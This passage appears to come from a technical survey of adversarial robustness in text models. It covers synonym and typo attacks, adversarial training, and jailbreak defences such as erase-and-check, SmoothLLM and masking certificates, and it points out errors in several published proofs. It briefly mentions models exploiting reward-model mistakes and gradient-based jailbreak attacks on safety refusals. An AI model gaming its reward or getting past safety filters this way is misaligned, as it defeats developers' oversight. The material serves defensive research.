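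The 90.7% also leaves out many errors. The test used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack, and the model's clean accuracy was only 63.3%. As a share of all questions, accuracy under attack was about 57%. Bouri and Saoud, whose figures serve as the baseline, describe their sample simply as 1,000 random test inputs. If it included texts the model already got wrong, the comparison looks like this:

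| Model and dataset | Growth bound matrix, under PSO | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Yahoo | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| LSTM, Yahoo | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| CNN, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |

On this reading, the older method does better in every row and under the paper's two other attacks. If the older figures also leave out the initial errors, S-GBT leads on Yahoo, where the CNN scores 57.4% with S-GBT and 49.0% with the older method. The reported gain of 23.4 points is unreliable either way.

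Bouri and colleagues derived S-GBT only for LSTMs and CNNs. In the LSTM, they compute it only for the last step in each reading direction, so it doesn't by itself limit the effect of words earlier in the text. Their CNN uses tanh because ReLU networks have zero curvature almost everywhere, which would leave the penalty nothing to reduce. Both kinds of growth bound assume that the text's length stays the same, so they don't cover inserted or deleted words.

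## 2023–2026: defending large language models

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that its output, one of a few labels, stays the same. A large language model writes free text, so a developer who wants a similar guarantee must first decide which changes in an answer count as errors.

### Answers without labels

A request can have many acceptable answers and many harmful ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that no token of the answer changes, while validity means that the answer never becomes one of a specified set of harmful answers. Changing the first word from "You" to "To" breaks stability but may do no harm. Their certificates cover poisoned training data rather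 than altered prompts, but the distinction applies to both. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a proof about the tenth token that takes the first nine as given no longer holds if one of those nine changes.

Safety researchers usually classify answers as refusal or compliance. This restores a label, but someone has to assign it, often using another language model as the judge. An answer's opening words are a poor guide. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, which don't show whether it could correct itself after starting an unsafe answer.

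Prompts also lack a natural perturbation set. An altered film review has to express the same opinion as the original, which limits the attacker to synonyms and other small edits. Someone seeking harmful help can reword the request completely or surround it with other text, as long as the answer provides that help. No word list or limit on edits describes all such prompts. Most research therefore addresses narrower questions, such as whether small edits change a model's answers to ordinary questions, or whether a model still refuses a harmful request after a limited number of changes.

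### Typos and synonyms in recent models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Some alterations were edits to letters or words, such as typos, extra spaces, split words and missing common words. For others, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. Model sizes are in billions of weights (B).

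| Model | Letter or word changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 0.0 |

Larger models lost only modestly less than smaller ones in the same family, despite having eight or nine times as many weights. Claude Opus 4.5 did only slightly better than the largest open models. Letting it reason step by step reduced its average loss under three kinds of word-level change from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5 might also have lost less with more reasoning.

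The paraphrases are the closest thing here to a synonym test, and they did little harm except to GPT-5. However, Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording. An attacker would look for awkward synonyms instead.

Everyday typing errors do less damage. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six models on French text with missing accents, missing apostrophes or typos in up to about 10% of the words. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3 8B and 0.7 for Qwen3 32B, and by 1.3 points for Gemma 3 4B and 0.6 for Gemma 3 27B. But the larger models' probabilities were not always more stable. The average loss on the correct answer rose by 0.024 for the largest Gemma model and by only 0.007 for the smallest.

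*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that larger models were more robust. At a typo rate of 10%, small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and large ones lost 3.7%. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores but did not seem to make them more robust to typos.

Researchers have directly compared synonyms and typos only on older or smaller models. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well GPT-2 predicted altered text. Its loss was 3.92 on clean text, 4.21 with synonyms for 5% of the words and 5.91 with typos in 5% of the characters. The two rates aren't equivalent, because a 5% chance of error in each character affects about 23% of five-letter words. But even with synonyms for 30% of the words, the loss was 5.43, still lower than with the typos.

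Most of these edits were random. In all six models that Chan and colleagues tested, replacement tokens chosen with HotFlip did more damage than random replacements in the same positions.

### Adversarial training without searching for prompts

Adversarial training for a language model needs prompts that currently make it misbehave. Searching for them is slow because each candidate takes a run of a very large network, and the search has to start again as the model changes. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead move the word embeddings of a harmful request, as Miyato and colleagues did for classifiers. In outline, their method, CAT, minimises

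average over harmful requests x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_safe(x + δ) ] + average over ordinary requests of L_useful

Here δ is the shift in the embeddings, L_safe is high when the model responds unsafely, and L_useful is the usual loss on helpful answers. Each step of the inner search takes one gradient calculation, which Xhonneux and Günnemann describe as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for prompts.

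Xhonneux and Günnemann found that robustness to shifted embeddings can carry over to attacks that change the prompt's text. As with classifiers, however, training on shifted embeddings doesn't guarantee protection against such attacks.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes WARDEN, which builds on CAT by giving harder examples more weight. The method finds the weights that maximise the weighted average loss, within a limit on how far they may move from equal weights. If KL divergence measures that distance, the weights are proportional to exp(loss/λ), where λ depends on the limit. With λ = 1, three examples with losses of 0.5, 1 and 2 get weights of 14%, 23% and 63% instead of a third each.

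Developers can also disturb the model's inner layers. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that different attacks suppress the same internal feature, which is associated with refusing. Their method, ReFAT, removes this feature during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. ReFAT made three models more robust to a wide range of attacks and used considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training.

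A model trained only on harmful requests can succeed by refusing everything. The second term in CAT's loss discourages this by training the model on useful answers. A variant called CAPO omits this data and instead trains the model to prefer one answer over another. Neither approach ensures that the model will answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Average scores on school-style exams are a weak test of this because few exam questions resemble harmful requests.

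In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) present some evidence that training on moved embeddings makes text-writing models less effective at their ordinary tasks, although it often protects them against several kinds of attack. They report a similar trade-off for MixAT, which combines moved embeddings with paraphrased prompts.

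### Training models that score text

Tamber and colleagues studied models that output a score, which avoided the problem of judging free text. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a question, and a reranker puts the best results in order. A reward model rates answers, and developers use its ratings to train text-writing models. Attacks on each of these models have a clear goal, such as making an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one.

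The defence combined four kinds of adversarial training, which used simple letter and word edits, word swaps chosen using gradients, perturbed embeddings, and inserted text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. An inserted-sentence attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good passage or answer. The last column gives performance on ordinary tasks, using a different measure for each kind of model.

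| Model and training | Simple edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 31.2 | 57.0 |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.4 | 57.7 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.3 | 62.4 |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.3 | 63.3 |
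| Reward model, combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 62.9 |

The training hardly changed task scores, but it made successful attacks take more work. Simple edits took an average of 276 steps against the robust reward model, compared with 98 against the ordinary one. But in these 2026 tests, word-editing attacks still usually succeeded when they could search at length against the defended model. Tamber and colleagues found that shorter searches made the models look more robust than they were.

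Defences against one attack often failed against another. Training a reranker on gradient-chosen swaps left it as vulnerable as before to inserted sentences, which succeeded 21.8% of the time. Training on inserted text reduced that rate to 0.2% but raised the success rate of simple edits from 94.2% to 96.2%. Earlier defences for reading comprehension and against misspellings had the same weakness.

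The experiment involved text-generating models only to test the reward models used to train them. A model in training tends to exploit its reward model's mistakes, writing answers that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary reward model and another with the robust one. Another language model compared the two copies' answers and preferred those from the copy trained with the robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and those from the other copy in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it concerns answer quality, not resistance to harmful requests.

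### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defence with a simple proof in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). They assume that an attacker takes a harmful request and adds at most d tokens to it. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. Erase up to d tokens from the prompt in every way that could undo such an addition.
2. Run a safety filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version.
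3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

One of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the attacker's original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check must also reject the longer prompt. A filter that catches 90% of plain harmful requests therefore catches at least 90% of them after any permitted addition. The proof does not rely on random sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty if the filter is deterministic.

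The computation depends on where the extra tokens may go. If they can only come at the end, covering 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If they can be scattered anywhere, even three added tokens in a 50-token prompt require

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 checks

The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, because erasing words from a reworded request does not bring back the original. It doesn't protect harmless prompts from rejection either, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless fragments independently, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The true rate is probably lower because the fragments of one prompt resemble each other.

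Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check on Llama 3 8B in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. The method cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 12.4%, but raised the time per prompt from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds. They call the method a heuristic, although the proof for added tokens is complete. Attacks can still succeed if the filter fails to flag the harmful request without the added tokens, or if the attacker makes changes the proof doesn't cover.

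### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the majority decides whether to refuse. If each copy independently disrupts the attack with probability α, a majority of N copies does so with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summing over every t greater than N/2

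With nine copies and α = 0.7, this is 90%. With α = 0.3, it is 10%, and adding more copies lowers it further.

To calculate α, the proof assumes that an attack stops working once random changes affect at least k of its characters. Nobody can verify this assumption for attacks that don't exist yet. A harmful request in plain language may remain clear after a few typos, in which case the formula guarantees no protection. SmoothLLM's guarantee is therefore not a certificate in the usual sense. Making models better at understanding misspelled text may even weaken the defence, because they can also read through the typos SmoothLLM adds.

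In tests by Cheng and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced the same attack's success rate to 3.5%, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 96.5% to 74.3%.

### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapted the masking certificates of RanMASK to models that a developer can query but not inspect. Their program has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps only a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
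2. The program makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, hides random words in each and fills the gaps with similar words.
3. It converts the copies into vectors, groups similar ones into clusters and discards every copy outside the largest cluster.
4. The tested model classifies the remaining copies, and the program computes a radius from their votes.

With ChatGPT-3.5, the average radius was 3.51 words on AG News, compared with 2.78 for RanMASK. The averages were 1.58 and 1.24 on SST-2, and 1.16 and 0.80 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. But none of these radii is a valid certificate for the original text. Filling the gaps from word lists made the process 6.8 times as fast as filling them with a language model.

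A radius of three on the shortened text doesn't guarantee a radius of even one on the original, because one edit to the original can change several words in the shortened text. For example, suppose the program reduces "a slow but watchable film with a superb finale" to "slow superb finale". If an attacker changes "watchable" to "charming", the ranking may produce "slow charming superb", which differs in two of the three positions. In a longer text, a new word near the start can shift every word after it, and the language model may also rank the unedited words differently. The radius would also apply to the original if a fixed rule chose the positions, such as keeping the first 50 words, because each edit could then change at most one of them.

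RanMASK's proof requires that the copies contain no information about the hidden words. CluCERT breaks this requirement by filling each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite" and the program hides that position, the copies of the original and altered texts may still get different fillers. The proof would hold if the program chose each filler based only on the words still visible.

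Clustering can also make an answer look more robust than it is. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies vote correctly, and the largest cluster has 550 copies, 520 of them correct. CluCERT then uses a vote share of 95% instead of 60%. But if an edit moves 60 correct copies from this cluster to the other and makes their votes wrong, the other cluster becomes the larger one. It now has 510 copies, only 80 of them correct, so the answer changes. The edit affected 6% of the copies, whereas a vote share of 95% suggests that the answer could survive changes to more than 40%. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius if it raises the correct answer's share, but a valid certificate would also need a limit on how far an edit can change the clusters.

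The last difficulty is the factor γ, by which they multiply the possible shift in the vote. They define γ as the highest probability, over all permitted edits, that an edit changes the prediction for a copy in which a changed word is visible. Their proof treats the filling as fixed for each choice of hidden words, so with a deterministic classifier an edit either changes a prediction or doesn't. The highest probability is therefore 1 if any permitted edit can change any prediction. In practice, they replace γ with the correct answer's vote share, assuming that the classifier's accuracy does not depend on which words the attacker changes. RanMASK made the same substitution for its factor β, and the substitution fails here for the same reason.

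CluCERT's results against actual attacks don't depend on its proof. On Vicuna, an older open model, TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 sentences with CluCERT as the defence and 52.3% with RanMASK. On AG News, the rates were 29.8% and 47.1%.

### The noise-augmented framework

Cheng and colleagues also classify randomly masked copies of a prompt, but they use the vote to decide whether to refuse the prompt. They mask only parts of the user's text and leave the system's instructions visible. Because language models handle gaps badly, the researchers first train the model to recognise harmful requests with parts missing.

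Their tests on Llama 3 8B included a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds unusually improbable. These are the results under the gradient-based attack:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 45.3% | 91.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 12.4% | 88.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 74.3% |
| Masking, 70% visible | 1.2% | 94.1% |
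| Masking, 50% visible | 0.5% | 86.5% |
| Masking, 30% visible | 0.1% | 68.2% |

The accuracy figures are doubtful. Cheng and colleagues say they measure accuracy on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, and report 94.1% with 70% of the text visible, but elsewhere they give 67.9% for the same setting.

The certificate has a more serious error. Let ρ be the share of copies in which all r changed tokens are hidden. The theorem requires the winning answer's lead to satisfy

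p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

but the proof beneath it derives

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

The second condition is the correct one and matches the masking bound for classifiers. With 70% of the tokens visible and one token changed, ρ is 0.3. The theorem then requires a lead of 0.4, while the proof requires 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

A simple case confirms that the theorem's condition is too weak. Suppose the model refuses every copy of a harmful request but complies whenever one particular changed token is visible. The vote on the original request is unanimous, so the theorem certifies the refusal. But after the change, the new token is visible in 70% of the copies, so the majority complies.

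The correct condition allows far smaller radii than the published ones, even with a unanimous vote:

| Text visible | Published median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

The published figures don't follow from the theorem as printed either. With 70% of the input visible, 100,000 masked copies and 99.9% confidence, the theorem's condition allows at most seven edits, yet the reported average radius under the gradient-based attack is 14.6. The proof also covers only substitutions, although the threat model includes insertions and deletions. The method may still be a good empirical defence, since the low attack success rates don't depend on the certificate. But Cheng and colleagues do not describe adapting the attacks to the random masking, so those rates may be too low.

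### The Defense Trilemma

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on such defences and checked the proof by computer. They give each prompt x a risk score f(x) and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The defence is a function D that turns each prompt into another one. The theorem has these premises:

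- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces, and distinct points in it can be separated.
- The score f is continuous, so small changes to a prompt change its risk only slightly.
- Both safe prompts and prompts above the threshold exist.

Under these conditions, no D can be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every prompt safe.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defence D leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged. As x approaches 0.5 from below, D(x) also approaches 0.5, so D(0.5) = 0.5 by continuity, which is at the threshold rather than below it.

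That failure may be harmless if an answer at the threshold is harmless. The risk must rise steeply enough near the boundary for prompts to remain strictly above the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues express this as G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is the steepness of the risk, K is the limit on how much the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the limit on how much risk it removes per unit of distance moved.

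The theorem doesn't cover most defences in use. Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, ensembles and human review. They also exclude blocklists and other discontinuous defences, systems that adjust their thresholds, and systems that may reject or redirect a prompt. Erase-and-check rejects prompts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The assumption of continuity also fits text poorly, because prompts are separate strings and a point between two of them is usually not a prompt. Bhatt and colleagues answer that a continuous score can always be drawn through a finite set of observations. A real filter, however, need not behave continuously between those observations. They also prove a version of their result for finite sets, in which a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must turn at least two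 different prompts into the same one. A developer might readily accept this, since the defence is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts.

Their experiments fit this narrower reading. They mapped the risk of 82 groups of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and applied a smooth defence to the map. The theorem predicted that three groups would stay unsafe. Those three did, as did 65 others, because the defence moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal risk and so barely reduced their risk. Discontinuous defences that could move prompts far enough left no group unsafe.

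## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the error on unaltered handwritten digits and film reviews. But PGD training made image classifiers less accurate on unaltered photographs, and certified training cut a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are inevitable, but they have been hard to avoid, at least on images. Bunzel compared 184 robust image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and only two of the robust ones were more accurate on unaltered images, each by about 0.4 percentage points.

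### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

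The average of the weak features predicts the class well, even though each feature is barely informative alone. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, so their average almost always predicts the wrong class. The attacker can't reverse the sign of x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1.

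A classifier that uses only x₁ is right with probability p, attacked or not. To do better on clean inputs, it has to trust the weak features when they disagree with x₁. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

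The reason is that clean and attacked inputs can look identical. On clean inputs, x₁ is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features then usually point to the correct class. A classifier with 1% error can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, x₁ is right 95% of the time while the weak features point to the wrong class. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the clean ones, so it again follows x₁ at most a fifth of the time. In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong class, so accuracy under attack is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. Lowering clean accuracy to 96% raises this limit to 76%, and lowering it to 95% allows 95% accuracy under attack as well.

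More training data can't help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier. But the result holds only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, the weak features supply information that it lacks, and the attacker can reverse the weak features together without changing the correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they built the task so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

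### Well-separated images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that standard image collections don't resemble this task. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers may usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. The classes were also well separated in three other collections, once the team set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

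If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on attacks.

Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train it. Even when the images in a collection are separated, an altered image may not keep its label, and about a tenth of the altered images in Bartoldson and colleagues' small trial did not.

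Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the practical difficulty is generalisation, meaning accuracy on inputs outside the training data. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, adding dropout to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most robust version gained only 0.2 points of clean accuracy from dropout and remained nine points below an ordinary network.

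### Limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that extra training examples can reduce accuracy even if all their labels are correct. In one of their examples, a linear model predicts a number from three features, and training selects the smallest weights that fit the data. The only training example has the values (0, 0, 1), which give no information about the first two weights, so training sets both to zero. Suppose their true values are 1 and 0. Adding a correctly labelled example with the values (1, 1, 0) means that these weights must add up to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The second weight was correct before and is now wrong, so the model's error increases on inputs whose second feature is much larger in magnitude than the first.

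The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. Predictions get worse overall if the second feature varies much more than the first in ordinary data. With variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 10) = 2.75. Enough varied examples would determine both weights and remove the problem.

Unlabelled data can supply some of this variety. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels new examples, and a second model then trains on attacked versions of both the old and the new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% with PGD training alone to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network's clean accuracy was 95.2%, or 96.4% when it also used the unlabelled images. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and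 robust models fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 with the extra data.

How the amount of training data affects the loss of clean accuracy is still not entirely clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small training sets, especially of handwritten digits, and hurt it on large ones. Both patterns can occur in a theory that Raghunathan and colleagues describe, where the loss from resisting a weak attacker first grows with more data and then disappears. In that theory, the loss never disappears for a strong attacker, whose changes can alter the correct answer. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the amount of training data is very important for learning robust image classifiers that generalise.

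### Which premises hold for text

Synonym swaps fit some of the premises of Tsipras and colleagues. A review's plain statements of opinion resemble the reliable feature, since swapping in a good synonym doesn't reverse them. Word choices such as "film" or "movie" resemble the weak features if one word is slightly more common in favourable reviews.

Whether the choice between synonyms helps a classifier depends on where the labels come from. If people label texts by their meaning, a classifier loses no accuracy by treating true synonyms alike. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, so the meaning of a mixed review may not settle its label. Small habits of wording could then help a classifier guess the rating, and a defence that ignores them would lose some accuracy, however much training data it had.

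The argument also requires the attacker to reverse most of the weak features at once. Certificates that cover changes to every word allow for this, but an attacker limited to two or three edits in a long review can't do it, so the argument is much weaker in that case.

Yang and colleagues' reply applies to text only if no altered text could have come from two originals with different correct answers. Synonym lists can violate this condition. "Cheap" can replace both "inexpensive" and "shoddy", so "an inexpensive phone" and "a shoddy phone" can both become "a cheap phone". A classifier can give that phrase only one label, so it can't be robust on both originals. Allowing any change within a set edit distance causes this conflict more often, as with "He loves cat" and "He hates cat".

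These losses come from the chosen perturbation set, and better training can't remove them. Raghunathan and colleagues list synonym replacement among the changes that keep the correct answer, so their argument about limited data applies only where replacements from the synonym lists do keep it.

### Losses from bounds, training and missing words

Training accuracy helps identify the cause of the other losses. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues fitted its training images almost perfectly, so its errors on new images suggest limited data or poor regularisation. By contrast, the certified IMDB network of Jia and colleagues made many errors even on its training reviews, so loose bounds are a more likely cause than a shortage of reviews.

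In *SAFER*, the same kind of network kept 88% clean accuracy with random substitution, which needs no such bounds. This result supports this explanation. The comparison is rough because the synonym lists differed, but most of the eight-point loss from interval training probably isn't inherent to the task. Weak optimisation can also reduce accuracy, and the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' LSTM depended heavily on how training introduced the bounds.

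Random deletion costs accuracy for another reason, since it hides words from the classifier, but Huang and colleagues lost little with their length-dependent version.

Recent tests of adversarial training on text have given mixed results. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that it made BERT and GPT-2 models more accurate under attack but less accurate on original text. Tamber and colleagues found little or no decline in performance on clean text in their 2026 experiments. Training a retriever on perturbed embeddings raised its average task score from 57.0 to 58.1. However, they chose the main training strength by looking for the lowest loss on clean development data, which favours settings that preserve clean performance. At high strength, the combined training gave their reward model a higher clean loss than ordinary training did.

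### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier that has learned to ignore synonym swaps may also ignore swaps that change the correct answer, a weakness that Jia and Liang called overstability. Clean accuracy may not reveal this weakness, because ordinary test sets contain few pairs of texts that differ only in one word that changes the answer.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for such errors in BERT. They used SQuAD2.0, which adds questions to SQuAD that the model should decline to answer because they are unanswerable. Their attack replaces names in a question with other names of the same type, and succeeds if the model gives the same answer with a higher probability. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed following a Spanish attack, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. It gave the same answer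 with 99% probability when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline".

The attack could change up to six names or words, trying up to 256 replacements at each step of the search. Changing names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Replacing other words with words of the same part of speech succeeded on up to 95%, but many of those questions made no sense. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and found that 84% of the name changes and 51% of the word changes had produced a valid question with a different answer or no answer.

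They then trained models on altered questions labelled "no answer". One defence used random name changes, and the other used changes found by the attack. The second dataset, NewsQA, has questions about news articles. The table gives percentages for the attack and F1 scores for ordinary questions:

| Dataset and training | Attack success | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
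| SQuAD2.0, ordinary | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, random changes | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, attack's changes | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, ordinary | 37.3 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| NewsQA, random changes | 20.8 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| NewsQA, attack's changes | 29.1 | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

On SQuAD2.0, random changes left the overall score the same only because a gain on unanswerable questions offset a 4.9-point loss on answerable ones. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from giving no answer more often. On NewsQA, the same defence improved both scores.

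Other tests suggest that the models did learn to read questions more carefully. The defences worked about as well against names that had not appeared in the altered training questions. Training with random changes also raised F1 on Jia and Liang's AddSent from 66.0% to 70.3%. Every AddSent question has an answer, so refusing to answer more often would have lowered the score.

In another test, each training paragraph contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can learn to pick out that number without reading the rest of the question. On test paragraphs with several numbers, F1 was 48.0% with ordinary training and 58.9% with random changes. A model whose training paragraphs also contained several numbers scored 80.5%, so random changes recovered only about a third of the loss.

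### Balancing the two errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether defending a model against synonym substitutions makes it ignore antonyms. They used MNLI, an entailment task, and QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Their synonym attack could change every word. Their antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. They left out neutral MNLI pairs and QQP pairs with different meanings, because replacing a word with its antonym would often leave those labels correct.

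Their own method, balanced adversarial training (BAT), adds a penalty to the usual loss:

max( 0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant) )

Here d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two inputs, x_syn is a version of x with synonyms, x_ant is a version with an opposite, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only if the version with an opposite is further from the original than the synonym version is, by at least m. With m = 1 and distances of 0.1 for synonyms and 0.3 for opposites, the penalty is 0.8. These are the results for BERT in per cent:

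| Training | MNLI: clean accuracy | MNLI: synonym attack success | MNLI: antonym attack success | QQP: clean accuracy | QQP: synonym attack success | QQP: antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 90.8 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 | 90.7 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 | 90.9 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| BAT | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 90.8 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

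SAFER reduced synonym errors most and increased antonym errors on both tasks, while clean accuracy barely changed. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on MNLI, where SAFER raised the antonym attack's success rate from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that A2T also makes models more vulnerable to antonym attacks, but their figures don't show this consistently. With A2T, the attack became less successful against BERT on both tasks and only slightly more successful against RoBERTa.

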